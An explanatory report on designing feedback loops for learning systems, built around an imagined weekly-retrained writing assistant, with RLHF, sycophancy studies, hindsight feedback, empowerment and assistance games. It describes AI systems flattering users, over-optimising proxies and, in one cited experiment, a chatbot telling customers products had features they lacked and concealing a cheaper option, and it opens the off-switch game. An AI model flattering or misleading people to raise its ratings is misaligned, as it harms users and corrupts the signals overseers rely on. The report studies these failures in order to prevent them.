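# Using feedback loops to keep a learning system's priorities aligned with its environment

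## What a feedback loop is, and what it means for both sides to benefit

A feedback loop is a process in which a system acts on its surroundings, the surroundings respond, and the response changes what the system does next. A helmsman turns the rudder, watches where the bow goes, and adjusts the rudder. Thermostats, blood sugar regulation, and AI systems that companies retrain on users' reactions work the same way. Cybernetics, the study of such loops, got its name in the 1940s from the Greek word for steersman.

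This report concerns feedback loops that contain a learner, a system whose behaviour changes in response to signals about its past behaviour. The learner's environment is everything it acts on and receives signals from, including people, other agents, resources and institutions. Somebody usually writes down an objective for the learner, such as a high average rating, but its behaviour may promote something else. Its "priorities" are whatever its behaviour actually promotes. The practical problem is to design the loop so that those priorities stay good for the environment while the learner keeps working.

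### Once round the loop

In a hypothetical example, a company retrains a writing assistant every week on its users' ratings. The action is drafting a cover letter that a user asked for. The effect is what happens after the user sends it to an employer, including whether they get an interview and whether they learn anything about writing letters. The signal is the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which they click long before any of this happens. The update is the weekly retraining, in which the company trains the assistant to produce more of what users approved of. The new version then starts drafting letters.

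The signal captures only a small part of the effect, and the rest cannot influence the update. The click comes within seconds, weeks before the interview, and the employer who has to read the letter never rates anything.

The weekly cycle has real precedents. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers ask its models for help with tasks such as writing and editing documents, and choose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers updated the models on these choices roughly once a week and sent the new versions back to the same people, who judged them a significant improvement. Meta's Llama 2 followed a similar weekly cycle, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The imaginary assistant's raters, by contrast,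 are customers who need the letter and aren't paid to compare replies carefully.

### Three time scales

The fastest feedback loop happens within a single conversation. The user replies "shorter, and less formal", and the assistant redrafts. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, and only the text it works from changes. Ten rounds of this can take a draft far from what the user first had in mind.

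A slower loop changes the model's weights from one retraining to the next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta, for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's engineers deployed a chat model, collected annotators' judgements and users' reactions, and trained scoring models on both. They used the scoring models to train the next chat model, then tested and deployed it. They went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks.

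A loop on this scale can also arise without anyone designing it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that GPT-3.5 learned from web data that included GPT-3 outputs people had thought worth sharing. The paper proves that retraining on outputs that users have kept or thrown away is equivalent to a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a binary reward. The users' choices therefore act as a reward function that nobody wrote down, and the paper treats this as a safety risk because such a function can be hard to control. In its experiments, a small model more than doubled its score on planning tasks within five generations.

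The slowest loop runs through institutions and takes years. Employers who receive a thousand polished letters for every post stop reading letters and set a timed test instead. Schools change what they examine. The company rewrites its rating form, or a regulator makes it do so. By the time the employers' new habits cause the company's subscriptions to fall, the assistant, which is updated weekly, has gone through a hundred updates, all driven by clicks.

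### Negative and positive feedback

Negative feedback reduces a deviation. Suppose a thermostat has a set-point (the target value from which departures in either direction count as worse) of 20°C, the room is at 16°C, and the heating closes half the gap every ten minutes. The temperature goes to 18, then 19, then 19.5. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation. If the installer crossed two wires, so that a cold room sets off the cooling and the gap grows by half every ten minutes, the temperature goes to 14, then 11, then 6.5. In both rooms, the change after one trip around the loop is half the size of the deviation that started it. Engineers call this ratio the loop gain, and here it differs only in sign.

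The British psychiatrist Ashby (1952) used much the same contrast in *Design for a Brain*. If a working thermostat set to 37°C is pushed up to 40°C, we can state limits within which its temperature will then stay, such as 36°C and 40°C. If one component is fitted backwards, we can state no upper limit below the melting point of the solder. Ashby counted six links in a gas thermostat, running from the swelling of a temperature-sensitive capsule through a lever and a tap to the size of the flame and back to the capsule. A designer can settle five of them and still not know whether the thermostat is stable, because stability is a property of the whole loop and depends on how the sixth link combines with the rest.

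"Negative" and "positive" describe how a loop responds to change, not whether its effects are good. A negative loop holds a system at a bad set-point as reliably as at a good one. Still, a learner that influences who rates it can slip into a runaway positive loop without anyone noticing, because each update looks reasonable on its own. Suppose that slightly more than half of the assistant's raters like ornate prose. The next version is a little more ornate, some people who prefer plain prose cancel, and the following week's raters favor ornate prose more strongly.

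There is an intermediate case, in which an error neither shrinks nor grows. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses language models that learn partly from text produced by their predecessors. With unlimited data, retraining simply copies the distribution of the training set: if P is the model's distribution over next words and Q that of the data, then P(t+1) = Q(t). To see what follows, let a fixed share *a* of the data be real text with distribution D, and let the rest come from the previous model. Then

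P(t+1) − D = (1 − *a*) · (P(t) − D).

If *a* is zero, the error passes from version to version for ever, so the loop needs some signal that the learner did not produce. If *a* is one tenth, less than half of the error is left after seven rounds. This calculation is simplified, but it agrees with the paper's conclusion that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training even when synthetic data is abundant.

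### Ashby's homeostat and Wiener's warning

Ashby also built a machine to show how a system might reach stability on its own. He assembled the homeostat in the late 1940s from military surplus parts (Haug, 2016, *The Thinking Machine*). Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnet's deviation from the centre sent a current to the other three units. If a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a stepping switch changed that unit's connections to another setting, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switching continued until the magnets returned to the centre. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations.

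Ashby tested the homeostat by reversing a connection while it ran. The magnets swung out of bounds, and the switches stepped through a few useless settings until one kept the magnets stable. He compared this with an automatic pilot connected to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round. The pilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would keep increasing it. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake only until the growing roll triggered a change of connections. In a lecture on Ashby's idea, Di Paolo (2006) describes this arrangement as a double feedback, in which a system interacts with its surroundings and a second loop alters the system's parameters when certain vital quantities leave their bounds. The weekly assistant has both layers, since it converses all day and changes its weights on Sunday. But unlike the homeostat, which changed its connections only when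 something had gone out of bounds, the assistant changes every week in whatever direction the ratings favour.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, called Ashby's principle "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". His own best-known contribution to the subject is a warning, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), that people may not understand what a learning machine is doing until it has finished. He started from programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Human control is itself a feedback process, and even strong controls fail if the information arrives too late, as when a driver with good brakes doesn't see a wall in time to stop.

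Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory was given the wrong purpose, and the delay in discovering this makes the mistake ruinous. An owner who checked his warehouse every evening would lose only a day's bottles. Wiener therefore held that if people cannot interfere efficiently once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He saw the same difficulty wherever two controllers work at very different speeds, including when the human is the faster one and the process, such as the development of science, takes generations.

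### Human feedback, proxies and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to build such a loop for a language model. People first compare pairs of replies to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to score the chosen replies above the rejected ones. In the usual formula, which Nie and colleagues also use, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score, so a reply that scores one point higher is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant until its replies score highly. The reward model makes this practical because it can score millions of replies that no person will read. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies what happens when developers repeat these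 steps, collecting new comparisons of each new model's replies.

It is also a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what people care about. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trace the problems with such proxies to two sources. Human judges are inconsistent, sometimes biased, and struggle to evaluate hard tasks. A reward model trained on their judgements may also learn an incomplete objective, or reduce a diverse society's values to a single score.

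An imperfect proxy can be useful for a long time. In the assistant's first weeks, clear and correct drafts earn better ratings, and users are better off for them. Later, most drafts are clear and correct, and the easiest way to earn another thumbs-up is to praise the user's clumsy paragraph or credit the applicant with experience she does not have. This is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. It is an example of over-optimisation, which means pursuing a proxy past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving and starts to get worse. How soon the proxy diverges from its purpose depends on how hard the learner optimises for it, and researchers can model this relation mathematically.

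Bai and colleagues looked for an early sign of this. They split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained assistants against the first model and also scored them with the second. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the assistants scored higher on the first model than on the second, so part of their gain did not carry over to an equally good reward model. Both models were proxies for human judgment, however, so the test cannot show at what point actual people became worse off.

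### Three standards of benefit

Claiming that a loop benefits both sides requires a standard for what counts as a benefit. One candidate is whether the loop serves people's own goals. This is close to the usual definition of AI alignment, which Ji and colleagues give as making systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Using this standard respects what people want, but finding out what they want is difficult.

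A second standard is that each side does better with the other than it would without it. Biologists use roughly this test when they call a partnership between two species a mutualism.

The third standard comes from Ashby, who called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an organism's essential variables within physiological limits. By his figures, human blood sugar should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and at least five bodily mechanisms act to keep it there. For a learner and its environment, the standard is that the conditions each side needs stay within safe bounds. One has to check this on the pair together, because Ashby showed that two systems that are each stable alone may form an unstable whole when joined.

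The standards can give different results. For example, a student who uses the weekly assistant for her coursework might earn 60 marks alone and 75 with help in September. By June, out of practice, she might earn 45 alone and 72 with help, and she then has to sit an examination without the assistant, where the pass mark is 50. If her goal was good coursework, the assistant has helped her achieve it. She also does better with the assistant than without it, by a margin that has grown from 15 marks to 27, and the company has kept a subscriber. But her own writing has fallen below the level she needs to pass the examination.

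The comparative standard gives the most misleading answer here because its baseline moved. Her marks fell both with and without the assistant, but they fell further without it, so the assistant's advantage grew. The company would have seen the loss if it had compared her with a similar student who never took up the assistant. Dependence always inflates the measured advantage over going without, so anyone who uses this standard should fix the baseline before the loop starts.

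The conflict can also go the other way. An assistant that refused to draft more than one essay a week might keep the student's skill within bounds but prevent her from reaching her own goal. Ashby's standard suits only a short list of conditions whose loss is hard to reverse, and her own goals should decide the rest.

### What "benefit" can mean for a learner

All three standards refer to both sides, and one side may be software. None of them requires the software to have feelings or interests. An engineer can measure at least three things on the learner's side: the reward it earns, how much people continue to use it, and whether it stays in operation.

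Meta's loop shows the first two in practice. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several user reactions, but ended up using only two of them to choose training examples: whether the user gives a thumbs-up and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long controlled tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions raised engagement over the baseline, by up to 19.4 per cent on the measure of depth. The learner benefited in the bookkeeping sense. It is unclear whether the users did, since a person may continue a conversation because it helps or because it is hard to leave.

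The assistant can also do well on one of the three counts and badly on another. The weekly assistant might get excellent ratings from a shrinking group of enthusiasts, and the company might then shut it down. The company may also benefit at the assistant's expense, if it can make more money by replacing it. Ashby's standard applies directly to the conditions the assistant needs to keep operating: ratings that still reflect what users think, text that it did not write itself, and customers who can tell a good letter from a bad one. If it flatters its users until their ratings are uninformative, or fills the web with its own prose, its next version will have worse data to learn from.

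## Choosing what the loop measures

The company behind the weekly assistant trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users give them freely and immediately. The company could record many other signals, but those that arrive quickly carry little information about what happens to the user later, and observing later events is slow and expensive.

### The candidate signals

An immediate rating applies to one draft, so in training it can be linked to the text that received it. Users judge some things well right away, such as whether the letter sounds like them, but they are poor at predicting whether an employer will believe it.

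Comparing two drafts avoids a common problem with ratings: one person may give three stars to a draft that another would give five. But the winner of a comparison can still be bad. If both drafts invent a qualification, the company learns only which draft reads better.

Observed behaviour includes whether the user sends the draft, how much of it she rewrites first, and whether she comes back. It covers the many people who never rate anything, and rewriting points to the sentences that failed. But it is also ambiguous, because a user who returns ten times in a month may love the assistant or may still need a letter that works after nine that didn't.

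Later outcomes, such as an interview, are closer to what she wanted, but they are rare and have many causes besides the letter. Suppose a new version raises the share of letters that lead to an interview from 10 to 12 per cent. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the company would have to follow about 3,800 letters from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. It would also have to wait weeks for employers to answer.

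Good outcomes for users can also hide a loss that everybody shares. Suppose 100 people apply for a job with ten interview places. The first ten applicants to use the assistant might win three places between them instead of one. Once all 100 use it, they still win only ten places, and the employer has 100 polished letters that no longer help him choose. Applicants all depend on his willingness to read letters, but users' ratings and results don't measure its decline. The company could measure it by asking employers every few months whether they still read letters. It couldn't trace the answers to particular drafts, so they are more useful for judging the whole loop than for training on single drafts.

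A more ambitious candidate is empowerment, a measure of people's ability to reach their own goals. The company would not need to know a user's goal, but it would need a way to estimate what she is able to do.

### Requisite variety

Whichever signal the company picks, it has to distinguish enough situations. Ashby made this requirement precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable states. Suppose a disturbance can take D values, a regulator has R possible responses, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R, because at least D/R of the disturbances must share a response, and those disturbances all lead to different outcomes.

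Suppose the assistant's first drafts are up to three paragraphs too long, and it responds by cutting paragraphs. The table shows how many extra paragraphs remain, with a negative number where the assistant has cut too many.

| Draft is too long by | Cut 0 | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 paragraphs | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 paragraph | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 paragraphs | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
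| 3 paragraphs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With all four responses available, the assistant can follow the diagonal and make every letter the right length. If it can only cut nothing or cut two paragraphs, it can narrow the outcomes to two at best, a surplus of 0 or 1. With only one response, there are four outcomes.

A poor signal has the same effect as a shortage of responses. The assistant may be able to make all four cuts but not know which one a draft needs. Suppose users click thumbs-up when a draft is at most one paragraph too long and thumbs-down otherwise. A click has two values, so the assistant can use it to choose between only two cuts, and some letters will stay a paragraph too long.

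With thousands of clicks, the company can work out which lengths people prefer on average. But no number of clicks will reveal a fault that does not affect clicking, such as a false claim the user has not noticed.

The law concerns the number of outcomes, not their quality, so someone still has to choose the set-point. An assistant that left every letter exactly one paragraph short would also have reduced four outcomes to one.

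### The good regulator theorem

A better-known result, from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), goes further and seems to require the regulator to contain a model of what it regulates. People often quote the paper's title as if it were the theorem.

In their setting, a system takes a state S at random, a regulator chooses a response R, and the two together fix an outcome Z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

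H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out. They proved that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy gives one definite response to each state. In other words, R is a function of S.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to it, the distribution of outcomes would become more lopsided and its entropy would fall, so the coin-tossing regulator was not the best one. Tossing a coin between responses that lead to the same outcome doesn't change the entropy, but Conant and Ashby remove it as needless complexity. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through a case with three equally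 likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets its usual outcome five times in six, with an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always chose the response that leads to that outcome, the entropy would be zero.

"Every good regulator is a model" overstates this in several ways. Conant and Ashby noted that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model if it is more complex than necessary. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that a function of S may have the same value everywhere and so carry no information about S. If the company replaced every draft with one standard letter, the length would never vary. This regulator would be optimal and as simple as possible, but it would contain nothing resembling a model of the drafts. The same essay repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F,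 which counts as a good regulator because its outcomes have very low entropy. Another essay, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary possibly the most misleading its author has seen in mathematics.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to preserve the intuition that a successful regulator needs a model. They note that Artificial Life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and hardware, has produced many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, but argue that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having one. On this view, whether an agent has a model depends partly on how someone chooses to describe it, so a designer cannot use the theorem to establish that a learner understands its users.

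The theorem also assumes that the regulator has exact information about the system's state. This limitation matters more to a designer than the slogan does, because a learner receives only its signal and will respond the same way to any two situations that produce the same signal, however different they are for the user.

Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulation that responds to errors from regulation that responds to their causes. A centre in a cow's brain generates heat after the blood cools, but nerves in the skin can detect cold air and trigger heating before the blood cools at all. Regulation that waits for an error always leaves some variation in the outcome, which responding to the cause can in principle remove. For the assistant, a rejected application is an error, and an invented qualification is one of the causes. The company can check each draft for invented qualifications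 against the user's CV before she sends it. It still needs the slower signals for causes it hasn't thought of, much as the cow keeps its response to blood temperature as a backup.

### When people approve of what harms them

Immediate approval can be a misleading measure, because people may prefer the reply that does them more harm. The strongest evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, whether or not it agrees with any factual claim.

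The researchers put three sets of queries to 11 models, four proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven open-weight ones from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another language model, which they had checked against human raters, judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39 per cent of cases, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

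The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points, so it is easy to misread as a ratio. The models date from the time of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current models may have different rates.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the cases. Someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

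Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit community had found the poster at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic reply compared with the critical one.

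| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

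Neither a warmer tone nor the label "AI" significantly changed these effects. In letters to the other party, 75 per cent of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

The same people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions. A company that trained on any of these measures would therefore select for replies that made people less willing to make amends. The researchers think this has probably happened already, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.

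Several limitations make the size of the effects uncertain. The participants were all in the United States. The researchers compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. They measured intentions right after a single exchange and did not follow up to see whether participants apologised. In the live chats, no outsider had established who was at fault, and a participant who was right may have lost nothing by becoming surer of it. The imagined disputes avoid this problem and showed larger effects, but participants had no real stake in them. These limitations do not weaken the finding that matters most for choosing a signal, that people's ratings rose while a separate measure of how they dealt with others got worse.

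### Asking again once the outcome is known

A natural remedy is to ask people to judge advice after they have seen its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They begin with what goes wrong in ordinary RLHF. When a user rates advice on the spot, she is partly rating her own forecast of how things will turn out, which the assistant has just influenced. The assistant can therefore raise its score by making her more optimistic. They model the immediate rating as an estimate of the average utility of the outcomes under the user's beliefs after the conversation. Hindsight feedback replaces those beliefs with the outcomes themselves, or with a simulation that doesn't take the conversation as input. Such a simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating to the user, because that can't make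 the simulated outcomes more favourable.

Waiting longer brings the rating closer to the full value of the advice. If each later period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the best and worst possible results in a period differ by one unit, then comparing two assistants after N periods misstates the difference between them by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 units when N is zero, about 3.1 after ten periods and about 0.4 after thirty.

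Most of the experiments simulated a shop in which a customer chooses among three products. He has one requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wants to meet it as cheaply as possible. Only the chatbot can see all the features. The customer's true utility is 0 if he buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks what he needs. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price he paid, so he scores 0.77 if he pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set is $1,438. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the consequences and supplied the feedback. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

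After training on immediate feedback, a small chatbot based on Llama-2-7b earned satisfaction ratings of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback lowered its ratings to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. When the researchers used the chatbot's own much weaker model as the simulator instead of the large model, true utility was still 0.12, which supports their argument that the simulation's independence matters more than its accuracy.

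They then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained one way or the other, this time based on Llama-3-8b. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
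| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If the company had looked only at the immediate ratings, it could not have told the two chatbots apart and, if anything, would have released the worse one.

However, hindsight was easy to provide in this test. The session took about five minutes, and the researchers could immediately reveal the outcome, which was a fact about a television. A user who wants to know whether a career change was wise may not find out for years, and she may never learn how much the advice contributed to the result.

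Liang and colleagues also report a case where training on hindsight failed. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained this way told him that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. He bought the more expensive one, found that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. Customers in training had learned how their own purchase turned out but nothing about the products they had passed over, so the chatbot was not penalized for concealing a better option. A company that collects hindsight ratings should therefore tell people, where it can, how the alternatives would have turned out.

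### Counting what people are able to do

Ratings, at whatever time the company collects them, depend on the user's opinion. An empowerment objective tries to do without it by rewarding the assistant for increasing the person's control over her surroundings. The usual definition comes from information theory. A person's empowerment in a situation s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is her choice of actions, S′ is the state that results, and I is the number of bits by which knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about, so someone with eight states within reach has three bits of empowerment.

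Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's control over her environment, known as her empowerment, instead of guessing what she wants. An assistant that guesses wrongly will work against her, but more control will be of some use for most goals she might have. Computing empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation, so as a simpler proxy they measured how widely the end states scatter when the person's actions are random. They tested the method with people who shared control of a simulated spacecraft landing. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended it to more complicated settings, including the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*, by learning compact representations of which futures follow from a person's actions.

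More options are not always better for people, though. Someone trying to give up gambling may want the assistant to help her block every betting site, which would count as a loss if the objective were to maximise options. Reaching a goal also closes off alternatives. Accepting a job means declining the others, so an assistant that maximised open options might encourage delay. Twenty versions of a cover letter may leave the user worse off than two good ones, because she has to read them all. Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer, as when applicants compete for ten interviews.

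*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) answers some of these objections. Its measure covers a wide variety of possible human goals and how well each person could achieve them, allowing for limited rationality and social norms. Options that nobody could find or use in practice therefore add little. The combined score across people gives extra weight to those with the least power, which discourages empowering one person by disabling another. The gambler's case remains difficult, because she has a good reason to want less power over her own future.

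An assistant can also raise this measure by making people dependent on it, as the student became. A user who can write two kinds of letter alone and sixteen with the assistant has one bit of empowerment without it and four with it. If a year later she can write only one kind alone but thirty-two with help, her assisted empowerment has risen to five bits and her unassisted empowerment has fallen to zero. The company should measure both. Given the objections, watching for a fall in what people can do unaided is more useful than aiming for a large number of options.

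### What a loop cannot correct from inside

All these signals can fail, and the learner has no independent way of finding out. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, makes this point about closed systems, which receive nothing from outside. In his setup, an observer outside the system judges how well the learner inside is doing, but the learner cannot receive that judgement, so it has to rely on an internal proxy such as a reward function. Schaul writes that "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself". Reinforcement learning is good at correcting behaviour that scores badly, but it cannot detect when the score has drifted away from what the observer wants.

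New ratings arrive all the time, so the weekly assistant is not a closed system, but during each retraining it learns from a fixed reward model. If that model scores flattery too highly, further training will produce more flattery, and the run will look like a success. Schaul observes that storing human preferences in a reward model this way makes a system self-contained but also exploitable.

He also describes human preferences as aligned by definition, but the experiments on sycophancy and hindsight give reason to doubt this. A shopper may express a preference before learning the facts and reject it a minute later. So a loop can receive fresh human ratings every day and still be closed to the information that matters. If users never notice invented qualifications, their clicks contain no information about the assistant's honesty.

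In some domains, feedback does not have to drift. One of Schaul's examples is a system that writes mathematical proofs and earns a reward only when a proof-checking program accepts them. He knows of no equally reliable test for language in general, and he suggests using many narrow tasks, each with a scoring rule that works for that task, and a separate critic that decides which tasks to keep. The critic can judge a task after seeing what it taught the learner, which is much easier than designing a flawless score in advance. A company can choose its signals the same way if the people who decide which ones to keep have evidence that is kept out of the learner's training.

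### Signals for the weekly assistant

For the imaginary company, this argues for training on two signals and keeping others back to check them.

One training signal is an automatic count of the claims in each draft letter that neither the user's CV nor their instructions support. It is narrow, but it is available before the letter is sent and does not depend on anyone's mood. It will miss a false claim that is already in the CV.

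The other is a delayed comparison. Four weeks after a request, the company writes to a random sample of users, including people who have cancelled, and pays them to reply so that it does not hear only from enthusiasts. It reminds each of them what they asked for and what they sent, lists any unsupported claims, and asks what happened. It then shows them the draft they received beside an alternative and asks which they would now prefer to have received. The company includes the alternative because of the dishwasher. The drafts come from a version that is four weeks old, but the company can still use judgements between two texts to train the current version.

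The company keeps the thumbs buttons on the screen because a sudden run of thumbs-down ratings is the quickest sign that an update has broken something. It no longer trains on these ratings, and it does not train on return visits either.

Every three months it also collects evidence that it never uses for training. It asks a panel of employers whether they still read cover letters and whether they believe them. It asks volunteers to write a letter without the assistant and compares it with letters they wrote before subscribing. It also tracks interview rates, pooling several months of letters because one week would provide too few. If the delayed comparisons keep improving while the employers' trust or the volunteers' writing declines, somebody outside the training team should have the authority to change what the assistant trains on.

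## Making the learner treat feedback as evidence about what people want

A learner can treat a thumbs-up as the goal itself, so that getting more of them is always better. It can also treat a thumbs-up as evidence about a goal it does not know, in which case the thumbs-up matters only for what it reveals about that goal.

Suppose that half of the weekly assistant's drafts are good. Users approve 90 per cent of the good drafts and 30 per cent of the bad ones, but if the drafts flatter them, they approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent of the bad ones. An assistant that maximises approval will flatter, because flattery raises its approval rate from 60 to 85 per cent. An assistant that treats approval as evidence uses Bayes' rule to estimate whether a draft is good. Approval raises that probability from 50 to 75 per cent for a plain draft, but only to 53 per cent for a flattering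 one. This assistant has no reason to flatter, because flattery doesn't improve the drafts and makes approval weaker evidence of their quality.

To work this out, the assistant needs an accurate model of how quality and flattery affect users' clicks. If it assumed that flattery had no effect, it would treat the extra clicks from flattery as evidence of better drafts. Most difficulties with this approach come from that model.

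RLHF uses both readings in turn. The developer treats people's comparisons as evidence when fitting the reward model, but reinforcement learning then maximises the fitted score as if it were the goal itself. Some older methods gave people's reactions to the learner directly, but they interpreted those reactions differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. TAMER treats a reaction as an estimate of an action's long-run value, while COACH treats it as an estimate of how much better the action was than the learner's current behaviour. If a person stops praising good drafts because she has come to expect them, a learner using TAMER will estimate that the drafts have become worse.

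### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the second reading into a formal model, now usually called an assistance game. It begins with Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine, and proposes that designers give the machine no specific purpose and let it learn the right one as it works.

The game has two players, a person and a learner. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H for the person and a_L for the learner. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_L; θ), where θ stands for the person's goal. The person knows θ, but the learner starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total of the shared reward, with later rewards discounted.

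Learning what a person wants is different from copying her desires. A learner that watches someone make coffee every morning should conclude that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself. Its objective is always to do well by her, and its observations only change its beliefs about what that requires.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach, even though the game doesn't reward teaching itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items in any mixture. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would earn her 1.02, but the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each,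 she earns only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The learner also has a reason to ask questions, because an answer can improve everything it does afterwards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) contrast this with RLHF, which discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant because the goal is to produce one highly rated reply.

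### The off-switch game

The same logic can give a learner a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner that is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by telling the person what it intends and letting her either allow the action or switch the learner off.

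Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 to her with equal probability, and only she can tell which.

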